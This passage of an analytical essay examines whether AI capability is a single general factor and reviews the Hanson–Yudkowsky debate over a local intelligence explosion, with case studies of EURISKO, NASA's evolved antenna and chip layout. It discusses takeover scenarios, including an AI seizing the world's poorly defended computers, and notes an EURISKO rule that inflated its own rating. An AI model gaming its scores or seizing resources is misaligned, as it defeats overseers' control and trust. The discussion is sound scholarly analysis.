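Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores, found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, and concluded that models trade one ability for another, for instance knowledge for coding. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations, so their negative average is not evidence of a trade-off. His five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The remainders must then add up to about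 zero, and if they are equally variable, their average correlation has to be −0.25. Krakauer found −0.24. The pattern among the remainders is still informative. Models that do relatively well on competition mathematics also tend to do relatively well on graduate science, and the same is true of school arithmetic and coding.

Larger and more recent samples still have a dominant factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 leaderboard of 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, in which the same model can appear more than once with different reasoning settings. The first component explained 79 per cent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75 per cent of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks, but the scores came from the same company as Zhu's, so this is only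 partly independent confirmation.

Zhu also tested how much a single number leaves out. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools, and they didn't form a factor of their own. But when Zhu hid one of these four and predicted its scores from the other benchmarks, a simple average accounted for 77 per cent of the variance and three factors accounted for 81 per cent. That small advantage held for the linear prediction methods, which worked best here, and reversed for methods based on decision trees.

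Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using answers from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers at least as well as any of the others. Larger models usually scored higher, but sometimes gained on one benchmark and lost on another. Hardy and colleagues warn that many entries are modified copies of a few original models, so 4,000 models provide much less evidence than 4,000 people would.

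The number of factors an analysis finds depends partly on its rule for when to stop adding them. Zhu mentions an earlier analysis that found three factors in 29 models, and another that found eight in 60 models under a more permissive rule.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its index value. Because all the curves use the same index, Epoch can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes a method of this kind, acknowledges that the method assumes one number can describe a model's capability, whereas in practice one model may be better at coding and another at tasks that involve images.

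The index therefore can't prove that capability is a single quantity. But it could have predicted benchmark scores badly if that assumption were far from true, and it predicts most of them well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports a principal component analysis of the same data, in which the first component explained about half the variance. This is much less than Krakauer or Zhu found, perhaps because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied and include videos, games and operating a computer. The second component was weaker and of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch called it "Claudiness".

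### What a training budget can explain

Epoch describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on apparently unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve everything at once. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each.

A general factor could arise in the contingent world if AI companies built five separate programs, one for each of five benchmarks, and sold them together as one model. None of the programs would help any other, but companies with more money would spend more on all five, so their models would do better on every benchmark. If budgets accounted for four-fifths of the variance on each benchmark, any two benchmarks would correlate at 0.8, and the first principal component would explain 84 per cent of the total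 variance. Similarly, expensive cars tend to have better engines, brakes and seats than cheap ones, but fitting a better seat doesn't improve the engine.

Real models also differ enormously in size, training data and training computing. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, found a factor that explained 85 per cent of the variance in performance and correlated at 0.48 with model size. Newer models also tend to score higher, because they usually benefit from more computing and better methods. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* cites a test with results from models as far apart as GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. If a benchmark covers only recent models, its ranking can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

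Several researchers have tried to remove these influences. Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, and his first component fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Models ahead of the trend on one benchmark still tended to be ahead on the other four. Zhu's first factor fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent of the variance that the benchmarks share, but the margin of error on this drop includes zero. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed the effect of model size from 19 sets of problems, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

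So something general remains after adjusting for date or model size. It could be a common ability, or some companies could have better data and engineers for every task. The adjustments may also remove too much. Subtracting the effect of age from children's test scores removes most of their mental development, which is real whether or not it is one process. Similarly, if larger models are better at everything because they have a stronger general ability, removing the effect of size removes part of that ability.

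The dominance of the first factor also depends on how researchers treat the scores. Kearns began with a factor that explained 72 per cent of the shared variance. Kearns then stretched the scale near its ends, so that going from 98 to 99 per cent correct counts for much more than going from 50 to 51. On the new scale, the two largest factors explained 41 and 37 per cent, and including size in the analysis barely changed this, giving 41 and 36 per cent. When Zhu made a similar change of scale on the 2026 leaderboard, the first factor became more dominant. It would therefore be unwise to treat any of these percentages as a measure of how general a model is.

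Researchers could help settle which of Epoch's two worlds we live in by changing one thing in a model and seeing what else improves. More correlations of the same kind won't settle it. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that they have never trained on, though outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

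### The dispute over a single scale

Some critics think the idea of general intelligence is confused, whatever the correlations. In December 2025, LeCun denied that it exists. As quoted by The Decoder, he argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, which he considers specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter's formula measures. Hassabis thinks a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains "are in fact extremely general".

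LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that real brains have little time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers now play far better.

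They are right that being able to learn something with unlimited time doesn't make a brain general in practice. But in using the chess example, they confuse how well people do a task with how many tasks people can do. Carlsen's defeats would show that human chess is far from the best possible, not that human ability is narrow. People can also learn to compose symphonies, repair pipes and remove tumours, and Hassabis was defending that range.

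Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. This is an odd thing to call specialisation, because a system that could learn such a wide range of tasks would have general intelligence in the ordinary sense. The remaining dispute is over their claim that a system with limited energy does better if it concentrates on fewer tasks. This must be true if the tasks have nothing in common, but when they share a lot, learning one may reduce the energy needed to learn the next.

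In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel object to measuring intelligence on a single scale. An overall score, like any measure of breadth, depends on how much weight each type of task gets, and two equally reasonable weightings might give the same machine very different scores. They expect AI to have "strange" intelligence, a mixture of superhuman abilities, subhuman ones and errors that few people would make. So neither a silly mistake nor an excellent IQ test score proves whether a machine has general intelligence.

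For today's benchmarks, the choice of weights may matter less than this suggests. If five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.8, the total of any two correlates at 0.89 with the total of any other two, so people who weight them differently will mostly rank the models in the same order. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also include abilities such as grasping objects and responding to emotions, which these benchmarks hardly test, and the weight given to those abilities could change the ranking completely.

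The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar argument in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He said that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do, but we don't consider squirrels more intelligent than people.

In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Eric Drexler divides intelligence another way, into the ability to learn and the ability to do things. We call children intelligent because of what they can learn and adults intelligent because of what they can do. An adult with a certain kind of amnesia may have great expertise but be unable to learn anything new. AI developers typically separate the two as well, by training a model first and then putting it to work. Drexler concludes that intelligence is a resource, and that advanced AI could be a pool of many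 systems instead of a single being. That is a useful warning against imagining one machine with one mind, but a pool of systems could still outperform people.

One practical response is to describe each AI system by a profile of its abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* rates tasks by how much they demand on 18 scales, then works out the abilities of 15 language models, which helps predict how the models will do on new tasks.

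Defenders of superintelligence can accept all of this and reply that one profile may be higher than another on every dimension. This needs only a partial ordering like Yudkowsky's, since a crate that is longer, wider and taller than a suitcase is bigger no matter how much weight we give to height. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". That definition doesn't require a single scale, and Kelly's squirrel doesn't refute it. Squirrels are better than people at only a few things, and a machine might be at least as good as people at everything.

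The reply is correct, but it matters how likely such a machine is. If 18 abilities varied independently, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems would beat the other on all 18 is about 1 in 131,000. Positive correlations between abilities make that outcome far more likely, and so do developers who work on whatever their model does worst. The general factor in benchmark scores therefore gives the reply some support, even if no single ability causes that factor.

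Knowing that one system is higher than another on every dimension doesn't tell us how much higher it is overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can grow exponentially only if there is a quantity that grows. A defender of exponential growth could use a narrower quantity, such as the time a system takes to complete a piece of research, but would then have to show that progress on it brings progress elsewhere. In Epoch's contingent world, someone has to pay for every improvement on every benchmark, and a machine could overtake people at everything without any of its abilities having helped improve another.

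## The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over parts and architecture

Before a machine could overtake people at everything, it would need a very large number of improvements. Hanson expects the whole economy to make them, with thousands of firms working on different parts and selling or copying the results. Yudkowsky thought one machine might make most of them itself by rewriting its own design. A local explosion, or "foom", is the hypothesis that one small project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world in this way. They have argued about it since at least 1998. Much of the argument concerns architecture, the overall plan of a system as opposed to the detailed content of its parts.

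### An argument about analogy in 1998

In September 1998, Hanson and Yudkowsky were discussing the growth of machine intelligence on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for future technology. Yudkowsky expected somebody to build a "seed AI", a program that improves its own code. Hanson asked where Yudkowsky's predictions came from, if not from other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky's reply on 8 September was, basically, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work".

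Yudkowsky reasoned that each gain in intelligence either makes the program good enough to find the next gain or doesn't. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further ones, ten improvements by the programmers lead to 100 in total, and progress then stops until the programmers think of something else. If each leads to 1.1 further ones, the total grows without limit. He therefore expected sudden jumps separated by bottlenecks, with slow progress only when people helped or added computing power.

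Hanson thought history gave reasons to expect a low figure. People try the easy big improvements first, so a smarter creature also faces harder problems. Economies improve as a whole, rather than through one creature improving alone. Easy big improvements are also very rare, so most growth comes from many small ones. He thought experience with writing AI programs showed the same thing.

Yudkowsky answered that evolution is a separate process from the brains it improves, and that a program improving itself would behave quite differently. He also denied that past growth had been smooth, arguing that Cro-Magnons had appeared suddenly and that AI research had produced a few big successes among many failures. One success was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb.

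But these are analogies too, even though Yudkowsky had said in the same message that "this is not a time for analogic reasoning". His argument shows that a small change in one figure can make the difference between a modest improvement and an explosion, but it doesn't supply the figure. He could hardly have avoided analogies, because nobody could measure the figure on a program that didn't exist.

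### Yudkowsky's mind of many parts

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described a mind as a "supersystem" of many specialised parts that depend on one another. This may surprise readers who expect a believer in foom to think that intelligence has a simple core. He drew on Cosmides and Tooby's evolutionary psychology, and blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that a single principle such as logic or parallel processing would explain everything a mind does.

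Some of the parts Yudkowsky described do jobs inside the mind instead of handling one kind of problem in the world. He compared them with the heart, which supplies the whole body with oxygen. A hunter can't hunt without one, even though the heart isn't specifically for hunting. Improving a part that every task uses improves every task. By contrast, if a mind has 1,000 parts and each task uses a random ten of them, improving one part helps with only about 1 task in 100.

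Yudkowsky also argued that complex mental machinery must be nearly the same in everyone. If an eye needed five genes and only a fifth of people had each one, 1 person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. He therefore wanted AI researchers to study what separates a human from an amoeba rather than the small differences that make one person cleverer than another.

Evolution can't plan, so it had to develop most of the parts for other purposes before they could form a general intelligence. Yudkowsky suggested that human designers, who can plan, start with crude versions of all the parts, already designed to work together, and that even a feeble general intelligence would then help to build the rest. This is how he got from a mind with many parts to rapid growth inside a single project. It is a large assumption, since a system that does every task badly may hinder its builders more than it helps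 them.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agree that minds have many parts. Hanson sees these parts as more like the tools in a workshop, where most jobs can still be done if one is missing, while Yudkowsky sees them as more like organs, which depend on one another.

### Engelbart's mouse and the human brain

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated foom on their shared blog in November 2008, Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns tools that help improve one another, and it keeps the improved versions to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

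The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart. According to Hanson and Yudkowsky, Engelbart proposed in 1962 using computers to create rapidly improving tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have ever foreseen the next decades of their field so well. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools don't seem to have made his team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson believed that most tools need many small insights, and he thought Engelbart's tools still lacked them.

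Yudkowsky was shocked that anyone would treat Engelbart's mouse as the same sort of improvement as a bigger prefrontal cortex. His dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (2008) illustrates how much a change in the optimiser itself can do. Two agents who have never seen an intelligence discuss the first humans. The Skeptic assumes that brains might be about 50 per cent faster than natural selection, while the Believer says a thousand times faster. Even the Believer's boldest guess is far too low. He predicts that in a billion years, when brains are more highly evolved, they will design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade.

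The Skeptic also expects chimpanzees to keep up with humans, reasoning that because they share 95 per cent of their genome with humans, they should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. The Believer has no proof that they won't be, but he suggests that thinking might depend on one last missing part, or that small advantages in learning might compound. Both agents badly underestimate what people will do.

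A reader objected that the dialogue makes radical change look possible but not probable. That seems right, since the Skeptic would have won if the two agents had argued about octopuses, which also have impressive brains. Yudkowsky said the dialogue's main purpose was to stop people dismissing such changes as absurd.

Hanson had a different explanation for why chimpanzees fell behind. Useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so better brains could spread only as humans spread. But people can copy each other's ideas. Hanson thought this was the main reason farming and industry gave their pioneers a much smaller advantage, and he asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from spreading in the same way.

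Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious, because a human couldn't install an improved mental algorithm even if AIs traded them with one another. Hanson replied that this was the key point and that he was still waiting for a clear argument. He had asked about other AIs, which might well be able to use the improvement. Yudkowsky's answer explains why people might fall behind machines, but not why one machine would get far ahead of all the others.

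They already agreed on much of what would decide the question. Hanson had listed conditions that help the best competitor get far ahead of the rest, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices. Others on his list hold it back, such as leaks, shared standards and a need for its rivals' products. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He focused mostly on that speed, and thought it helped to explain why human brains had taken over and Engelbart hadn't.

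### Hanson's argument from modules

In 2011 Hanson mocked the idea of an intelligence explosion by describing a "betterness explosion", in which someone discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to become better at everything, including theories of betterness, until he can take over the world. The story is silly because "better" is only a word for whatever we happen to want, and Hanson thought "intelligence" was much the same sort of word. A reader objected that nobody would look for one mechanism behind better tea and better planets, whereas a single mechanism might well support many kinds of thinking. The reader was right that the two words could differ in this way. Hanson's parody can't settle whether mental tasks do share a mechanism, because that depends on how minds work.

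Hanson set out his own view of minds in 2014, after reading *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people. What he doubted was that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could go within weeks from losing to a single person to taking over the world. His argument comes to this:

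- Intelligence is the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks.
- Each task uses many modules.
- A system that works well, or innovates well, over a wide range of tasks needs thousands of good modules.
- One small project can't improve that many modules faster than the rest of the world, which is also doing its best to improve them.

When a task needs many modules, improving one of them can help only so much. Suppose a task needs ten modules, and each does its job correctly 90 per cent of the time. The task succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and making one module perfect raises that only to 39 per cent. Raising all ten modules to 99 per cent would raise it to 90 per cent, but on Hanson's view that would take ten separate pieces of work.

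Hanson compared believers in foom to someone in the year 1000 who knows that industry is coming and will involve iron and coal. This person might imagine a blacksmith who forges an industry for himself and uses it to make everyone in town bow down. Real industry needed thousands of inventions, and it exists in thousands of places.

The blacksmith comparison is a good warning against picturing a huge change as an object that one person can hold. But it assumes that superintelligence will resemble industry, which is what Hanson had to show. Someone in 1930 could have said just as confidently that destroying a city takes hundreds of aircraft, but in 1945 a single aircraft was enough. This example doesn't count wholly against Hanson, because the atomic bomb required an enormous project and the Soviet Union had its own bomb four years later.

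When computer programs began to beat the best Go players, Hanson added a comparison with firms and nations. A small, secretive team can greatly improve one product in a single step. A nation contains many teams, so it grows more steadily, and it would badly harm itself by refusing to share ideas with other nations. A Go program has a narrow range, like an ordinary product, but Hanson expected software that could do almost every mental task in an economy to develop more as nations do.

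Much of the difference comes from averaging. Suppose a typical firm's output fluctuates by 20 per cent a year, and a nation has 10,000 equal firms whose outputs vary independently. The nation's output then fluctuates by only 0.2 per cent. But if one invention raises every firm's output by 20 per cent, the nation's output also rises by 20 per cent. Having many parts makes progress steady only when the parts improve separately, so the comparison works for AI only if no single change can improve most of the modules at once.

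In a 2023 interview with the writer Richard Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson said that any ordinary corporation is already "a superintelligence of sorts", and that firms and cities improve themselves without taking over the world. Investors also look for the places where improvement is cheapest, so he asked where vastly faster improvement would suddenly come from. One possible answer is that a machine could copy itself, whereas a company can't make 10,000 copies of its best engineer. In reply to Bostrom on such advantages, Hanson said that all software has them, including the software of rival projects.

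### Whether one project could supply the modules

Yudkowsky can accept that intelligence is an average and that every task uses many modules. His best reply is that one general learner might produce the modules. A project that improved the learner would then improve all the modules at once, and this single change could raise the success rate in the ten-module example from 35 to 90 per cent. One reader of Hanson's argument said the important step would be a module that can create modules.

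Hanson had anticipated this, writing that a project could become much better at learning only by becoming better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. He supported this in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) by saying that in schools, companies and nations, most of the value of tools comes from many specific ones and little from the most general ones. He said we shouldn't expect the tools of the mind to be different.

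Hanson's evidence is weaker than it looks because it leaves out the human brain. People use their brains with every other tool, but this gives nobody an advantage because their competitors have brains too. His claim that there are hundreds of kinds of learning has also become harder to defend now that a single network can learn so many different tasks. But these networks learn from text and code that millions of people wrote, so a small project does not create their modules alone.

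The comparison with apes poses a difficulty for both men. Yudkowsky can point out that a few million years of evolution turned an ape's brain into one that could design aircraft, and argue that a modest change in architecture improved nearly everything. Hanson told AI Impacts that the change mainly allowed people to accumulate culture. In his view, this required somewhat better abilities to watch others, imitate them, control the hands and make distinct sounds. After that, each generation could build on what earlier ones had discovered, but a person without any culture would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee.

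The small genetic difference doesn't show whether Hanson or Yudkowsky is right. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 35 million single letters. Most of these differences probably have no effect, but the rest could still change thousands of modules.

Hanson's explanation also partly supports Yudkowsky's position. If Hanson is right, a modest change to the brain enabled people to acquire thousands of skills that evolution had never built, so a producer can become far more capable without thousands of separate changes to its own design. But people took tens of thousands of years to acquire those skills, and they learned them from one another. Hanson regarded the threshold as a one-time gain, so on his view AI developers shouldn't count on finding another.

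A small project might also buy or copy most of the modules instead of building them. Suppose the rest of the world makes 1,000 useful improvements a year and offers 900 of them for sale, while the project makes ten and keeps them secret. The project can use 910 improvements, and a rival can use the same 900 plus its own. Buying therefore lets a small project keep up, but only its own discoveries can put it ahead. Hanson pointed out that a project that keeps its discoveries secret also gives up the money it could have made from them.

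Hanson thought that improving thousands of modules would require far more innovation than projects like those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could manage, but that depends on how much work each module takes, which he did not estimate. At 20 person-years each, 5,000 modules would take 100,000 person-years, and the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. At 2,000 person-years each, they would take 10 million, which is probably more than any research project so far has used. Neither calculation would be very useful if the machine did most of the work itself.

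Hanson also appealed to his nine years as an AI researcher, in which he had never seen one architecture do hugely better than other reasonable ones. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes fifteen of Hanson's reasons for thinking foom unlikely, the first being that architecture had mattered only modestly in 60 years of AI research. A reader complained that the works Hanson cited didn't support such strong statements nearly as well as he implied, and Muehlhauser agreed. Hanson told AI Impacts that he might change his mind if he saw big single innovations that had made a large difference to a system's performance, or important differences in architecture between human and primate brains.

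### Black boxes, tools and services

Other critics doubt that the most capable intelligence would be a single system. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall made this case in an essay for the Foresight Institute, which promotes research on nanotechnology. He complained that people who talk about superintelligence treat it as a black box. He said they draw a line from cockroaches to humans and place superintelligence somewhere further along it. He thought this explained as little as saying that a Designer made all living things.

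Storrs Hall began with the physicist Richard Feynman and the mathematician John Tukey, who found that they counted in different ways. Feynman used a sort of inner voice, so he could do other things while counting as long as they didn't involve talking. Storrs Hall argued that every way of thinking makes some insights easier and others harder, so no individual could discover everything humanity has. Science and markets progress because people with different habits of thought work on the same problems.

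A single machine could contain many ways of thinking, and Storrs Hall accepted that its designers would want this. But he doubted that one big brain would be better than many small ones. Evolution produced clever octopuses, birds and primates, but never a superintelligence, and he took this as a sign that several brains are more efficient beyond a certain size. However, an animal has to feed its brain and fit it through the birth canal or into an egg, and it can't connect its brain to another animal's with a fast cable. Storrs Hall acknowledged that machines would have different limits.

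His guess was that minds would be rarer in proportion to their size. That gives little reason to rule out large minds, because for every 1,000 minds of size 1 there would be one of size 1,000, with as much brainpower as all the small ones together. Storrs Hall needs a separate reason to think that the range stops a little above the human level.

Vinding goes further than Hanson or Storrs Hall and thinks intelligence is "tools all the way down". He counts brain structures, hands, languages and computer programs as tools, and thinks nothing further in the mind deserves to be called intelligence. He compares intelligence with a country's GDP, which is a single figure that predicts a great deal but depends on countless things, and which nobody fears will suddenly explode when it reaches a certain level.

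Vinding also argues that even a million times as many programmers would soon run out of something else, such as chips or energy. Faster growth would then require improving the whole economy. This is a serious problem for the idea of an intelligence explosion within weeks, because factories and power stations take years to build. The problem is less serious if better software can do much more with existing computers, but we can't tell how much more from Vinding's comparison with GDP.

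In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler described how an AI economy of this kind might work. He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each doing a limited task such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing a program. Services would also develop new services. AI could therefore speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself, and the whole collection could be as broad as a general intelligence.

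Drexler's picture shows that recursive improvement doesn't require a single machine with a single mind. But the services have to work together, and defenders of Yudkowsky's view think the parts of an intelligence work together much better inside one system than as separate AIs scattered around the world. A company can order bolts from a supplier because it can specify exactly what it needs, but a half-formed idea is much harder to specify. Drexler's picture also leaves open who would own the services, and one company might own nearly all of them.

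### Many parts and many owners

The number of parts in a technology is a poor guide to how many organisations control it. A machine for printing the most advanced computer chips has about 100,000 parts, and for years only the Dutch company ASML sold such machines, partly because it is hard to make so many parts work together. A short algorithm, by contrast, may be so easy to copy that its inventor has an advantage for only a few months. If general intelligence turned out to have a simple underlying principle, Hanson would be wrong about modules, but knowledge of the principle might spread very quickly.

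The shipping container is a good example of a new architecture that didn't produce one winner. A reader of Hanson's 2014 argument pointed out that the American businessman Malcolm McLean reorganised ships, lorries and ports, none of which he had invented, around a standard metal box. This made nearly all of them more useful, which counts against the claim that architecture matters little. But ports and shipping companies worldwide adopted the box, and a shipping line that McLean later owned went bankrupt in 1986.

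To get from many parts to growth that many organisations share, Hanson therefore needs further premises about sharing and cost:

- Improvements reach rivals before the leader has gained a decisive advantage.
- The rivals' systems are similar enough to use them.
- A project loses more by keeping its discoveries secret than it gains.
- No single project can afford to make most of the important improvements itself.

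He had reasons for all of these. Employees change jobs, researchers publish, and companies sell their best tools because they need the money. But similarity between systems doesn't guarantee that people will reuse good ideas. In 2002 Yudkowsky complained that later AI programs had hardly used anything from EURISKO, and that even Lenat's next project apparently hadn't. A project with rich backers could also afford to sell nothing for several years.

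These premises are about innovation, but a project might instead grow by taking resources from others. Hanson's description of foom includes an AI that becomes extremely good at stealing resources. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that several people can use the same good design, whereas an AI that seized most of the world's poorly defended computers could keep others from using them. The East India Company came to rule much of India through conquest and taxation, not by improving its products faster than everyone else.

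Growth could also be explosive without being local. In a comment under Muehlhauser's post, Storrs Hall agreed that foom was unlikely, but he expected something like the boom in aviation after the Wright brothers showed their aircraft in Paris. Once people saw that flying worked, money and talent entered the field, which sped up progress and attracted more money. Such a feedback loop operates across a whole industry, and any one company gets only part of the benefit.

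The premise that improvements reach rivals in time is the hardest to judge, because it depends on how fast the leader is growing. If a rival copies everything after a fixed delay, then

leader's advantage = 2^(delay ÷ leader's doubling time)

If a rival takes three months to copy the leader's advances, a leader whose abilities double every year is only about 19 per cent ahead. A leader whose abilities double every week is about 8,000 times ahead with the same delay. Bostrom expected the delays between projects to resemble the years or decades between different countries' first nuclear weapons or rockets. Delays that long would be decisive in a fast explosion but much less important in slow growth. Hanson can't rule out a local explosion by pointing to sharing alone, because he also has to assume that the leader isn't already growing much faster than its rivals can copy.

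## What success at a narrow design task is evidence for

A success supports one view over another only to the extent that the success would be more likely if that view were true. This applies to premise 4, the claim that strength in one domain carries over to others, which people often defend by pointing to a machine that has designed something extremely well.

Suppose you think two views are equally likely. On the broad view, skill at design carries over between domains, and on the narrow view, each domain needs its own skill. A machine then designs an excellent bridge. If this success had a probability of 0.5 on the broad view and 0.4 on the narrow one, your confidence in the broad view should rise to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4), or 56 per cent. If it had a probability of only 0.1 on the narrow view, your confidence should rise to 83 per cent, even though the bridge is no better.

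Publicity weakens the evidence further, because we mostly hear about successes. Suppose 20 teams try to build such a machine, and each has a 0.1 chance of success on the narrow view and a 0.5 chance on the broad one. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 88 per cent on the narrow view and nearly 100 per cent on the broad one. If all you know is that somebody succeeded, your confidence in the broad view should rise only from 50 to 53 per cent.

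To estimate these probabilities in a real case, it helps to know what the machine searched, who chose the search space and the score, and what still worked when the task changed.

### EURISKO's fleets

In July 1981, a fleet designed by Lenat's program EURISKO won a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on up to 100 ships. Lenat (1983) explained in *EURISKO* that a ship had 50 parameters with about ten possible values each, giving roughly 10^50 possible ships. The battles involved little skill, so the better fleet usually won.

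Lenat described the game to EURISKO in 146 concepts, such as weapons and agility, and gave it a reasonable fleet of 20 large ships to start from. The program varied the fleet, simulated battles between the variants, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new rules of thumb. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson 1984) puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 50 ships and its opponent lost its entire fleet.

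Lenat looked through the results every morning, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and EURISKO 40 per cent, and said neither could have won alone.

Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit did no harm. Lenat readily admitted that little of this would apply to real navies.

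The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of EURISKO's best designs illegal or useless. But most of its general rules still held, including one that the best choice is usually just short of the extreme. Its new fleet, mostly fast ships with no armour, won again. So some of what EURISKO had learned carried over, though only from one version of a game to the next.

Lenat also tried EURISKO on other subjects, with mixed results. In circuit design, it found a simple device that computes two logical functions at once, after an expert had advised Lenat to describe circuits at a higher level. In 500 hours of mathematics, it considered about 1,000 new concepts, 200 of them interesting, but found no powerful new rules specific to set theory or number theory. It never played Go very well. Whenever it modified its own control code, it introduced a bug. One of its new rules got almost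 the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture.

Lenat's earlier program AM had also struggled outside its original subject. It started with set theory and rediscovered arithmetic, but as it moved further from set theory, the share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed this to AM's inability to find powerful new rules for the fields it opened up. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) remarked that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but no automated super-mathematicians followed.

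The tournament victories would have been fairly likely even if the narrow view were correct. EURISKO had a fast simulator, a thick rulebook that few people had explored, and an expert who corrected it every morning. A much simpler program that simulated 10,000 battles might also have won. EURISKO's record on other subjects is better evidence, and suggests that its general framework was useful in many domains, but only after people had supplied the right concepts for each.

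### The ST5 antenna

In March 2006, NASA launched three small satellites for its Space Technology 5 mission, with antennas whose crooked shape came from a computer. Linden, Hornby and colleagues described each possible antenna as a series of instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". An evolutionary program varied the instructions, and a simulator calculated how well each antenna would work. The score multiplied three penalties, including one for a signal that was too weak in the directions that mattered.

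A pair of evolved antennas was 93 per cent efficient on a model of the satellite, compared with 38 per cent for a pair a contractor had designed in the usual way. The evolved design also took about three person-months of work instead of five.

While the first version was in testing, NASA changed the orbit, so the antenna also had to send a signal straight up. The engineers knew their original plan of four identical arms couldn't do this, because the arms' symmetry cancelled the signal in that direction. They restricted the search to a single unbranched arm, changed how it scored designs, and had a new antenna in about four weeks.

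For another satellite, TDRS-C, the same group chose a different basic shape, a different way of encoding it and a different score. Preparing the program and producing the first design again took about three months, and the search allowed for up to 25 million simulated tests. The idea of evolutionary search and much of the group's experience carried over, but people adapted the method to the new task, just as they had adapted the instructions for the first antenna from their earlier work on robots made of rods.

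This success should hardly change anyone's mind about premise 4, because a good simulator and millions of trials were likely to produce a good antenna whether or not the premise is true.

### The dispute over chip layouts

In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a learning program could arrange the large blocks of a computer chip, such as its memory, in under six hours. They said the layouts were at least as good as those of human experts on all the key measures. The program places the blocks one at a time on a grid, then gets a score based on wire length, packing density and wiring congestion. These measures are quick substitutes for what engineers care about, such as the finished chip's speed and power consumption.

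Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, disputed the claim. Their main comparison was with simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. They found that annealing gave better results with less computing.

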